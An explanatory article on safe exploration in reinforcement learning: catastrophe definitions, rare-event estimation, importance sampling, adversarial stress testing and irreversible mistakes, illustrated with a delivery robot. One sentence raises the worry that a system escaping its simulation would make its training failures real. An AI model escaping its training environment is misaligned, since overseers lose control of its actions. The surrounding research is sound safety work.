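# The Costs of Learning from Rare Catastrophic Events: Exploration, Safe Reinforcement Learning, and Harm During Training

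## Exploration, catastrophe and harm during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. It acts, observes the results, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it to master games, control robots and train language models. Errors in a video game are harmless, but a robot or vehicle that learns the same way can hurt people before it has learned not to. If the harm is severe but rare, it may come after thousands of attempts with no sign of danger. Researchers call the problem of learning without causing such harm *safe exploration*.

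### A robot with two roads

A delivery robot makes the same trip many times and can take either of two roads. It never crashes on the safe road. The short road saves 1 minute per trip, but the chance of a crash on it is either 0 or 1 in 1,000 per trip, and nobody knows which. Each crash counts as a loss of 5,000 minutes, which covers repairs, lost deliveries and damage to other people. If the short road is dangerous, the robot loses an average of 5,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 minutes per trip to crashes, for a net loss of 4 minutes. If the road is not dangerous, the robot gains 1 minute per trip. A single trip provides almost no evidence about which is true, because even on a dangerous road 999 of every 1,000 trips end without a crash. It takes thousands of trips to tell the difference.

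*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, uses "agent" for the learning program and "environment" for everything the program acts on. At each step the agent is in a state (for the robot, its location, the weather and the parcels on board) and chooses an action, such as turning onto the short road. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The robot's reward could be the minutes it saves minus the minutes it loses. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that earns a high total reward.

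The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. As Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, set it out, the model has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′ once the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. A policy π then has a value in every state, the reward the agent can expect from there onward:

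$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, starting in state s, and E is the average over all random outcomes while the agent follows π.

The agent has to try actions because it does not know p and r. If it knew them, it could compute the best policy without leaving the depot.

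The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used γ = 0.99 for their test agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. At that setting, a minute lost 100 steps from now counts as much as about 0.37 of a minute lost now. This changes little for the robot, because the minute saved and the risk of a crash fall on the same trip. It would matter much more if one trip on the short road damaged the brakes so that they failed 1,000 trips later. If each trip counted as one step, discounting would shrink the 5,000 minutes to about 0.2, less than the minute saved, and a perfectly trained robot would take the short road.

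Regret is the total reward a good reference policy would earn over T trips minus the reward the agent earns while learning. Each trip on the short road adds 4 minutes of expected regret if that road is bad, and each trip on the safe road adds 1 minute if the short road is good. Theorists usually require regret per step to fall to zero as T grows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this standard allows any number of mistakes, of any size, as long as the average vanishes. One crash averaged over a million trips adds only 0.005 minutes per trip. The usual guarantees also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes or start over, and they can fail badly when it can't. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents its theorem about destructible agents as a fundamental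 negative result for safe exploration.

### Why ordinary exploration ignores danger

An agent exploits when it takes the action it currently estimates to be best, and explores when it takes an action with uncertain results in order to learn from them. A robot that starts on the safe road and only ever exploits will never find out whether the short road is harmless. If it is, the robot will lose a minute on every trip. An agent that starts without knowing the results of its actions has to do some exploring, and most of the theory is about how to do it with few wasted steps.

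The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise exploits. With ε at 10% and two roads, the robot takes the short road on at least one trip in twenty. Unless the designer lowers ε, the robot keeps doing this even after it concludes that the road is bad, and if the road is bad, it will keep crashing about once every 20,000 trips. Early in training, the share of random actions is often much higher. In most of their environments, Leike and colleagues started one of their agents with ε at 100% and lowered it to 1% over 900,000 steps.

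A more refined rule is optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes an agent that considers all the environments consistent with the data so far and acts as though the most favourable one were real. The agent loses nothing if the action turns out well, and learns something if it turns out badly. This rule gives nearly optimal algorithms for simple problems, but it is dangerous for the robot. Before the first trip, two environments are possible, and the favourable one has no crashes, so the robot takes the short road. An uneventful trip is consistent with a good road, so it takes the short road again. Only a crash can rule out the favourable environment, so if the road is bad, an optimistic robot keeps taking it until it crashes.

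In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) noted that both kinds of rule "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations". Neither rule represents danger. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Random choice does not distinguish between the two experiments. They suspected that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random. But they thought a little prior knowledge is often enough to identify the safer option, such as learning about tigers by buying a book about them instead of buying a tiger.

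Engineers can often prevent catastrophes with a hand-written override. In an example from the same paper, a helicopter controlled by a learning agent climbs automatically whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every failure in advance for an agent that runs a power grid.

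*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration among five practical research problems, but both the term and the research are older. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, had already warned that trial and error may damage "the learning system (or any other system)", and tested a safer method on parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. Leike and colleagues later defined the problem as getting an agent to respect its safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. Their test puts a robot that is not waterproof on an island and gives it its distance from the water at every step, which makes the danger easier to avoid. A delivery robot without such a measurement gets no more warning of a crash from its hundredth safe trip on a bad road than from its first.

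Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) write in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent, which learns which actions pay off without building a model of its surroundings, will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. In each of the three Atari games they used, an agent without human oversight caused more than ten thousand of the outcomes they had designated as catastrophes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the same work for a much larger figure, on the order of a million for a standard agent, and either number would be unacceptable outside a game.

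### What counts as a catastrophe

Researchers use "catastrophe" in at least three ways, and the definition affects what a method has to achieve. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Plaut and colleagues use the word for any irreparable harm, including large-scale disasters, serious medical errors, a crashed robotic vehicle and discriminatory sentencing. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if a human overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. By this definition, driving too slowly while learning is merely sub-optimal, but hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic.

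A pedestrian's death is a catastrophe under all three definitions, which differ mainly in borderline cases. A robot that smashes its own arm has done reparable damage, since the arm can be replaced, but an overseer may well forbid it. Only Christiano also requires that the agent made a catastrophically bad decision based on observations it could reasonably be expected to handle. A crash that no decision could have prevented would therefore not count against the agent, regardless of how many people it hurt.

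The overseer's definition classifies actions, which makes the short road hard to judge. Turning onto it does no harm at least 999 times in 1,000. Whether the overseer should forbid it depends on whether the road is bad, and the overseer knows no more about that than the robot does. Judging actions works well when a person can see the disaster coming, as when a car is heading straight for a wall, but much less well when the danger is a small probability that nobody has measured.

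Researchers also disagree about whether catastrophes can be weighed against the benefits of exploration. Amodei and colleagues describe safe exploration as avoiding consequences that "outweigh the long-term value of exploration", which implies that they can. Christiano scores a learning algorithm separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and the reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs, and doesn't specify how to trade one against the other. Keeping the scores separate seems closer to how people talk about deaths. But a company can't use them to decide whether to try the short road until it chooses how much probability of failure it will accept, and that choice again weighs catastrophe against reward.

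Here, a catastrophe means an outcome so harmful or irreversible that later good performance cannot make up for it. The robot's crash qualifies because the robot never recovers the 5,000 minutes it loses. Recovering them would take 5,000 trips on a good short road, but a crash proves that the road is bad, so the robot returns to the safe road, where it saves no time.

### Rare by chance, or rare because few states lead there

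Suppose the short road is bad and the robot crashes on one trip in 1,000. Every trip might carry the same small risk, from a loose stone that no sensor picks up. Or the robot might *always* crash when ice covers the bridge and a lorry comes the other way, which happens on one trip in 1,000. A log of crashes over a year could look the same in both cases.

The two dangers call for different remedies. With ice and a lorry, an engineer can recreate the dangerous situation on a test track or in a simulator and watch what the robot does, and the robot can learn to wait at the bridge on those days and use the short road on all others. With the loose stone, there is no special situation to recreate, and the robot can lower the risk only by avoiding the road or driving more slowly along all of it. *Online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes*, a post that works out an idea of Jessica Taylor's,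 deals with the ice-and-lorry sort of danger, where a learner that waits for risky situations to occur needs a great many samples. Which sort a danger belongs to also depends on the robot's equipment. If the robot had a camera good enough to see loose stones, what was chance would become a recognisable state.

### Where the learning happens, and who pays

Most reinforcement learning research takes place in simulators. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that unacceptable outcomes do not exist there, since at worst someone restarts the program. The only cost is the developer's computing time. But simulators can fail to match the world. Saunders and colleagues argued that for many tasks nobody can simulate human beings accurately, and that safety matters most in tasks involving human beings. If a simulator omits the ice on the bridge,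 a robot trained in it may crash on that ice for the first time in the real world. The Taylor post adds a stranger worry, that if a system could escape its simulation, its failures during training would have real consequences.

An agent can also learn in the real world before its release, on a test site or under supervision. Much of the harm then falls on the developer's hardware and nearby staff. If the agent learns on a public street, the harm can also reach other road users. Saunders and colleagues compare the human driver who oversees a self-driving car to the licensed driver who sits beside a human learner. In both cases, other road users are exposed to the learner without having agreed to it.

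After release, customers and strangers bear most of the harm. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Saunders and colleagues cite, reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down, and the people who read them had no part in the experiment. Learning can continue after release, so this harm is not only a matter of ordinary reliability. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet situations that their training did not contain. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, arguing that every interaction is exploratory and may end in catastrophe as long as an agent is uncertain how the world responds to its actions.

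In Christiano's post, whether a catastrophe during training counts as failure depends on the setting. His online version counts a single catastrophe at any time as failure, while his batch version starts with a set of training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty. Ignoring catastrophes during training is right for a simulator, but for a robot that trains on a public road, it would leave out the people the robot hits while training.

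### Training-period harm and long-run gain

Training-period harm is all the harm an agent's actions cause in the world while it is still learning, whether before or after release. It differs from regret because a robot that keeps taking a long, safe road when a good shorter one is available accumulates regret but harms nobody. An agent can also cause harm that its reward doesn't measure. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which will probably knock over a vase in its path. The robot may have zero regret even if it breaks the vase.

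Long-run gain is the benefit, including harm avoided, that the learned policy brings over its later use. For the robot, this gain depends on whether the short road is good or bad. If it is good, trying it does no harm and saves a minute on every later trip, or 100,000 minutes over 100,000 trips. If it is bad, each trial trip causes 5 minutes of expected harm, and the robot learns only to return to the safe road it could have used all along. Others may still benefit from the lesson. If a second company's robots already use the same short road and switch to the safe one after hearing of the crash, they save an average of 4 minutes on every later trip.

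The total in minutes doesn't show who gains or loses them. The company and its customers gain the minute saved on each trip, while whoever was crossing the road when the robot crashed may bear much of the 5,000-minute loss.

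## How rare catastrophes are discovered: trial counts, oversampling and adversarial search

Suppose the short road is bad. The chance that the robot makes n trips on it without a crash is then 0.999ⁿ, which is still 37% after 1,000 trips. More than a third of robots on a bad road would have a clean record at that point, and the share drops to 5% only at 2,995 trips. For a crash chance of p per trip, the number of trips that gives a 95% chance of at least one crash is

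$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply this formula to a simulated left turn that ends in a crash about 1.7 times in a million, and get 1,762,193 attempts.

The robot first crashes on trip 1,000, on average. If the company then sends it back to the safe road permanently, the robot has lost about 4,000 minutes overall, because the crash lost 5,000 minutes and the earlier trips saved about 1,000.

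The same formula, solved for p, gives the rule of three. If the robot has made n trips without a crash, any crash rate above about 3/n would have produced at least one crash with at least 95% probability, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the rate. After 1,000 crash-free trips, the limit is 3 in 1,000, three times the rate the company fears. If each crash counts as 5,000 minutes, the short road is worth taking only if the rate is below 1 in 5,000, and lowering the limit to that rate takes about 15,000 crash-free trips.

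The company's task is easier if it is right that the rate must be either 0 or 1 in 1,000. In that case, 2,995 clean trips are 20 times as likely on a good road as on a bad one. The chance that the road is bad also depends on what the company believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 5%. If the company was 90% sure the road was bad before the trips, it should still put the chance at about 31% after them.

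One crash is enough to show that the road is dangerous, but measuring *how* dangerous takes many more. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of trials N that brings the standard error down to a fraction r of the true rate:

$$N > \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

To be 95% confident that its estimate is within 20% of the true crash rate, the company needs a standard error of about 10% of that rate. That takes roughly 96,000 trips, including about 96 crashes. If crashes were ten times rarer, the robot would need 960,000 trips and would still crash about 96 times, so measuring the rate this precisely means losing around 480,000 minutes to crashes, however rare they are. The same calculation gives the number of miles a self-driving car must cover before anyone can show that it is safe. Most methods for avoiding so many real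 trips and crashes move the testing into a simulator and then try to produce crashes in far fewer trials.

### Guessing where the danger lies

A company may have several routes or driving policies to compare, and it may already suspect where catastrophes are most likely. *Online Learning 2*, the post on Jessica Taylor's idea, treats this comparison as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only that option's result. In each trial, the learner meets a situation x, drawn from the distribution P of situations it will face after deployment. It picks option i and observes a reward R of at most b and a catastrophic risk C. Its net reward is R − C/τ, where τ is a small number representing how much risk the designers tolerate. With τ = 0.001, a catastrophe that is certain to happen (C = 1) lowers the net reward by 1,000 units.

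Catastrophes do no harm while the learner explores, either because they happen in simulation or because human overseers only evaluate the choices. Afterwards the learner has to commit to one option. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average payoff of that option should be within ε of the best. The standard method is an algorithm called Median Elimination, which tries all the remaining options, discards the worse half and repeats. The number of trials it needs is

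$$N = \Theta\!\left(\frac{K\,(b + 1/\tau)^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The squared term is the trouble. It measures the distance between the best and the worst possible payoff, and the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. Payoffs that range over 1,001 units therefore need about a million times as many trials as payoffs that range over one.

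Taylor's idea is to replace this problem with a tamer one that has the same answer. Let Qᵢ be the distribution of situations in which option i leads to catastrophe. The learner does not know Qᵢ but has a guess at it, Q̂ᵢ. In each trial it draws one situation x from P to measure the reward, and a second situation x′ from the guess to measure the risk. The surrogate payoff is

$$S_i = R(x,i) - \min\left\{a(b+\varepsilon),\ \frac{P(x')\,C(x',i)}{\hat{Q}_i(x')\,\tau}\right\}$$

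Dividing P by Q̂ᵢ corrects for dangerous situations being more common in the guess than in the world. The cap works because no option can earn more than b in reward, so an option whose average penalty exceeds b + ε already scores more than ε below one that never causes a catastrophe. A larger penalty would widen the range of payoffs without changing the choice. The factor a allows for errors in the guess, and must be large enough that Q̂ᵢ gives every situation at least 1/a of its true share of the catastrophes.

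The cap reduces the term (b + 1/τ)² to (b + a(b + ε))². If b = 1, τ = 0.001, a = 2 and ε = 0.1, the term falls from 1,001², or about a million, to 3.2², or about 10, so the learner needs roughly 100,000 times fewer trials. For two roads and δ = 5%, ignoring constants, the learner needs about 6,100 trials, compared with 600 million for the standard method.

The saving depends on how good the guess is. If a is 500 instead of 2, the learner still needs about a third as many trials as the standard method, and at a = 1,000 there is no saving. If the guess leaves out a dangerous situation, no value of a is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. The learner also has to know P, which few people know for a public road, and at least one option must carry no risk in any situation. According to the post, a guess with a grain of truth for every option and every situation may be very hard to find.

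A commenter on the post doubted that the number of trials has to grow with the square of the penalty. The commenter suspected that the square appears only because the analysis ignores the target probability of catastrophe, and pointed out that a learner could simply test an option repeatedly. The rule of three supports this. A penalty below ε means a catastrophe rate below ετ, here 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 trials per road without a catastrophe would establish that with 95% confidence. Most of the 100,000-fold saving therefore comes from comparison with a wasteful method, since the surrogate's 6,100 trials for both roads are only about a tenfold saving over simple repetition.

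The learner needs even fewer repeated tests if it draws them from the guess. Suppose catastrophe is certain in the dangerous situations and a = 2. At least half the draws would end in catastrophe, so five draws would have at most about a 3% chance of all missing the danger. But such a test rejects an option for *any* risk, however small. A reply to the comment named this as the main difference, since the surrogate trades catastrophes against reward at a chosen rate. The difference matters for the robot, which might accept a road with one crash in 50,000 trips.

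A sequel to the post drops the clean split between exploring and deploying. At each step the learner either explores, seeing the risk but earning nothing, or deploys, earning a payoff it cannot see. Its regret and its number of exploratory steps both grow as T^(5/6) over T steps, whatever the risk tolerance. Ignoring constants, that is about 100,000 exploratory steps in a million. The sequel still assumes a risk-free option, and notes that many AI systems can avoid catastrophe by staying inert but a self-driving car cannot.

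### Importance sampling

Taylor's surrogate uses importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often than they occur and reweights the results to remove the bias. Suppose the danger on the short road is ice and a lorry together, which happens on 1 trip in 1,000. Engineers build a simulator that lets them set how often this happens, and they choose 1 trip in 2.

Each simulated trip then gets a weight, its real probability divided by its simulated probability. The weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for a trip with ice and a lorry, and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for an ordinary trip. A crash loses the robot 5,000 minutes, so it counts as 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 minutes in the average, while an ordinary trip has no crash loss and counts as 0. Half the simulated trips are of each kind, so the average crash loss is 5 minutes per trip, which is the correct figure. Without the weights, the robot would estimate the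 loss at 2,500 minutes per trip.

The simulated results are now all 0 or 10, instead of mostly 0 with an occasional 5,000, so their average settles quickly. An estimate within 20% of the truth takes about 96 simulated trips instead of 96,000 real ones.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built this into temporal-difference learning, a standard method that revises its estimate of a state's value after every step. They considered events that happen independently of the agent's actions, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Their algorithm also adjusts the simulated rate of the rare event automatically. It starts by making the event happen half the time in every state, keeps a running estimate of the share of the state's value that comes from the event, and moves the simulated rate towards that share.

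The first test used small random problems in which a rare event had a probability of 1 in 1,000. For every step the new algorithm took, ordinary temporal-difference learning got 2,300, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event, and the new algorithm was still more accurate. In the second test, a program built and maintained a telecommunications network between ten North American cities, where each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm settled on simulating a failure about once every 54 days per link. Its estimates converged quickly, while the ordinary method's were erratic and reached the same value only on longer runs. Each episode simulated ten years of daily traffic, so faster convergence greatly reduced the computing required.

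The algorithm takes the true rate of the rare event as an input, and Frank and colleagues expected that learning the rate from data would be difficult in practice. A company therefore can't use it to find out whether the robot's crash rate on the short road is 0 or 1 in 1,000, because the company would have to set that rate in the simulator itself. The method is useful when people know how often something goes wrong but not how much harm it will cause over the following weeks.

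It also evaluates only a fixed policy, but later researchers extended the idea to agents that are still improving. Ciosek and Whiteson's (2016) method learns which rare conditions to oversample while it improves the policy, and it is guaranteed to converge to a locally optimal policy. In *FIRE* (2022), Siew, Sharma and colleagues trained a program to decide where a mobile network should keep backup copies of its users' services. They made server failures, which are rare in use, frequent in training, and used weights to correct for the difference. The program learned to place backups that cut costs when servers failed, but ordinary Q-learning (which learns the value of each action in each state) did not.

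Oversampling can help training even without the weights. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) pause training at intervals, test the agent from many stored states, and concentrate further training on the states where it falls furthest short of the best result seen nearby. On a grid racetrack where the car must reach the finish without hitting a wall, their agent succeeded with probability 0.74, compared with 0.50 for standard deep Q-learning and 0.65 for an earlier method that also restarts from stored states. It still failed about one time in four, which is far too often for a company to let it drive.

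### Dangers that build up over many steps

In many accidents no single event is unusual. Another car accelerates a little, a sensor misjudges a distance, the road is damp, and only the combination is fatal. Because no single probability controls the outcome, engineers have to change the probabilities at every step of the trip. The trip's weight is then the product of the ratios of real to simulated probability at all its steps. If the real probability exceeds the simulated one by 10% at each of 100 steps, the trip has a weight of almost 14,000, and one such trip can dominate the average.

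In theory, the ideal sampling distribution would produce only failures, each as often as it occurs among real failures, and the estimate would have no random error. But constructing that distribution requires the failure probability, which is what the sampling is meant to estimate. Adaptive methods approach it in rounds. They run the simulator, find which disturbances brought the system closest to failure, make those more likely and run it again. If there are no failures to learn from at first, the cross-entropy method, one of the oldest of these, starts with a looser definition of failure. For the robot, it might first count any trip that comes within five metres of a lorry, then two metres, then only collisions. Subset simulation also tightens the definition in steps, but it multiplies the chances of moving from each step to the next, so that a 1-in-1,000 event becomes three steps of 1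 in 10.

Xu and colleagues treat the rest of the world as an opponent whose moves the method learns. In their left-turn test, the opponent is the other car. The method converged after about 1,000 episodes, by which point three-quarters of the simulated turns ended in a crash. Ordinary sampling would need the 1.76 million attempts calculated above to have a good chance of even one crash. The method thus found crashes with far fewer simulations, but it estimated their frequency poorly. The true rate was 1.70 in a million. Over five runs, the average estimate was too high by 1.08 in a million, and the standard deviation was 2.88 in a million.

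Crash counts can be badly misleading. In the same test, a version of the cross-entropy method produced crashes even more often than the method of Xu and colleagues, yet it estimated the crash probability to be close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspected that it had concentrated on a few kinds of crash and missed the others. A developer who trusted that estimate would release a car more dangerous than the test suggested.

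Corso and colleagues studied this failure in a controller that balances a pendulum and can drop it to the left or to the right, with a failure rate of about 2 in 100,000. After 50,000 samples, plain sampling's estimate of that rate was off by about 100% on average. When disturbances could take any value, a method that learned a single way of disturbing the pendulum was off by 51%, nearly always too low, because it tended to find only one direction of fall. With two separately learned ways, each could specialise in one direction, and the error fell to 10%. The pendulum has two known directions of fall, but nobody knows in advance how many ways a delivery robot can fail. The methods also broke down when there were many disturbances to control at once. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, reports that practitioners who already use similar techniques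 see such high-dimensional scenarios as a key limitation.

Language models are an extreme case, since an output is a long chain of random choices among tens of thousands of word fragments. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's weights until it produces the rare output often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. The search needs no examples of the output to start from. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the work of finding the alteration. The researchers tested two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller one, with 128 samples per estimate, the error stayed within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a 1-in-10-million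 risk from a 1-in-a-billion risk, but not to set a precise limit on either.

Researchers are still studying how to put error bars on these estimates. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples, as the rule of three does for plain counting. Many published driving tests offer no such guarantees, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises work that reports failure rates without statistical evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

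### Searching for crashes

An engineer who wants to fix a system rather than measure it can drop the weights and just look for failures. Until recently, researchers had tried this almost only on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In a simulator, another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

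Two thousand ordinary simulations, which took 26 hours, produced no collision. By the rule of three, this shows only that the collision rate under that noise is probably below 1 in 667. The team then used two search methods. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning agent chooses the noise and receives a higher reward when the vehicles come closer together and when the noise is more plausible. The other method trains a diffusion model (the kind of program behind many image generators) on the 30% of noise patterns that brought the vehicles closest together, then samples new patterns from it.

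After 1,000 training episodes each, the stress-testing agent caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and the diffusion model in 3.1%. The diffusion model's result may be more informative, because its crashes were more varied and more plausible, while the agent's followed a single pattern and relied on much less likely noise. In four of the diffusion model's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five were failures of the planner, which engineers can fix. Neither percentage measures how often the truck would crash on a highway, because both methods choose noise to cause crashes.

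### Christiano's adversary

Search can also be part of training. In Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes*, the agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what it observed and did. During training, an oracle, such as a quality analyst, can label any transcript as catastrophic or not. The transcript may be invented, so the agent can learn from disasters that never happened, even before its first real episode. The agent cannot consult the oracle during a real episode because there is no time.

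With unlimited access to the oracle, a simple procedure makes any competent learning algorithm safe. Before each real episode, the procedure runs the agent in every possible environment. If a run is catastrophic, the procedure adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and restarts the search. The agent therefore makes its catastrophic mistakes in these trial runs, before the real episode. The number of corrections is at most the time the algorithm needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. But the search is far too long to be practical. If a robot can observe ten different things at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try.

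Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second learner that plays the environment. The adversary wins a game if the transcript is catastrophic. When it wins, the agent and the adversary both train on the result, and the count of games restarts from zero. Once the agent has survived N games in a row, it goes on to a real episode. Christiano hopes that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the world cannot either.

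Adversarial search has an advantage over both Taylor's model and importance sampling, since nobody has to know how likely anything is. But a run of games without a catastrophe is evidence only about the adversary that played them. By the rule of three, 3,000 such games would show that this adversary wins less than about once in 1,000 games, and a weak adversary could win that rarely even against a dangerous robot. Christiano saw serious problems with the approach and did not expect it to work on its own, although he thought it could be combined with other techniques. He also thought a human oracle would be enough only for weak systems. A powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person, so the oracle would have to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the agent.

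The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe no matter what the environment does. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called this a strong assumption in a comment. If the environment can do anything a computer could calculate, and the oracle judges only what the agent observes, then for every catastrophic observation, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. For example, a tree could fall on the robot whichever road it takes, so no policy would be fully safe. One solution is to limit what the environment can do. The other is to have the oracle judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome, but Shah argued that the agent would then learn to avoid only catastrophes that someone could have foreseen.

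Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the post already covers this, since its oracle sees actions as well as observations and faults the agent only for bad decisions. Shah answered that he was asking how the oracle would work in practice, and that the post should have said that the oracle must be able to judge whether an agent is accountable. rmoehn agreed. On the short road, the oracle would be no better able to judge this than a human overseer, since neither knows the crash rate.

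### What the simulator leaves out

None of these methods can reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out. Reweighting can correct for a danger that the simulator shows too often, but if the programmers forgot about ice, the simulated crash rate at the bridge is zero, and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. An adversary that controls only lorries will never try ice. The simulator may also include a danger at the wrong rate. If engineers set the real frequency of ice and a lorry together at 1 in 1,000 when it is 1 in 500, importance sampling will give them a very precise estimate that is only half the true loss.

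Warner and colleagues partly avoided the second problem. They set the noise at the limit the truck's specification allowed, reasoning that a sensor within the specification should do no worse. They did not measure a real sensor's noise because doing so is expensive and the result differs for every set of hardware. A tester can use such a limit without knowing the true rate. But their limit covers only errors in the position of the nearest vehicle, and they did not examine how well the simulated crashes match real ones.

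A policy can also transfer badly when the simulator contains every danger but models ordinary driving slightly inaccurately. If simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the robot may learn to brake late, which never failed in training but will cause crashes in the rain. More oversampling would not reveal this problem, because the extra trials would use the same simulated tyres.

Suppose training in the simulator removes every crash that the simulator can produce, and leaves the rest of the short road's 1-in-1,000 risk untouched. If the simulator covers 90% of that risk, the robot still crashes once in 10,000 trips. Those crashes lose an average of half a minute per trip, less than the minute the short road saves. If the simulator covers only 70%, the average loss is a minute and a half, and the robot should stay on the safe road. The simulator has to cover at least 80% of the risk for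 the short road to be worth taking, and no experiment inside the simulator can show whether it does. To check on the road itself that the remaining rate is below 1 in 5,000, the company would need about 15,000 trips without a crash. If the rate were exactly 1 in 5,000, the robot would crash three times on average in that many trips.

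## What a learner can guarantee when mistakes cannot be undone

If the simulator leaves out a danger, the robot can discover it only in the real world, where it may get just one chance. Suppose a flood closes the safe road and leaves two identical-looking bridges that the robot has never crossed. One is sound and leads to customers the robot can serve for years, while the other will collapse and drop the robot into the river, where nobody will recover it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the Heaven or Hell problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

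No learning method solves this problem. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it works and 0 for each step it spends in the river, over T steps, and let q be the probability that it picks the left bridge. Its expected regret is about (1 − q)T if the left bridge is sound and qT if the right one is. The larger of these is at least T/2 for any q, so no choice of q makes regret per step fall to zero in both cases. The robot can't improve its odds by exploring, because the only way to test a bridge is to cross it.

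Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same argument with two environments. In one, action a keeps giving a reward of 1, while action b sends the agent permanently to a state where the reward is 0. In the other, a and b swap roles. Every algorithm has regret proportional to T in at least one of the environments, even if it is designed for only these two.

### Guarantees that assume the problem away

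Many learning algorithms come with a proof that regret per step approaches zero, but each proof needs an assumption that rules out mistakes the agent cannot recover from, such as a robot getting stuck in a river. One common assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the robot can always climb out. Another is that someone returns the agent to its starting point after each episode, as a programmer restarts a game. In bandit problems, where actions have no lasting effect on the environment, it is enough to assume that no single loss is too large. Under any of these assumptions, an agent that tries everything can later make up for its early losses.

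Another way around the problem is to change the definition of regret. A theorist can compare the robot at each step with the best that any policy could do from where the robot now is, rather than with a robot that chose the other bridge. At the bottom of the river every policy earns 0, so the robot has no further regret. Kosoy points out that some definitions of episodic regret work this way, since they compare every episode after the one in which the agent fell into a trap with the best it could do from inside the trap. Algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This does no harm in a simulator, but Kosoy considers it unacceptable for spacecraft, surgery or rescue work when no simulator reflects the physical world well enough to train in.

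### Why an optimal learner has to try everything

A weaker guarantee is that an agent will eventually do as well as it can from whatever situation it has ended up in. Theorists call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if it meets this standard in every environment a computer could simulate. Even a robot stuck in the river meets the standard if nothing it can do would improve its situation. Yet Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in a dangerous world, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses all further opportunity to destroy itself.

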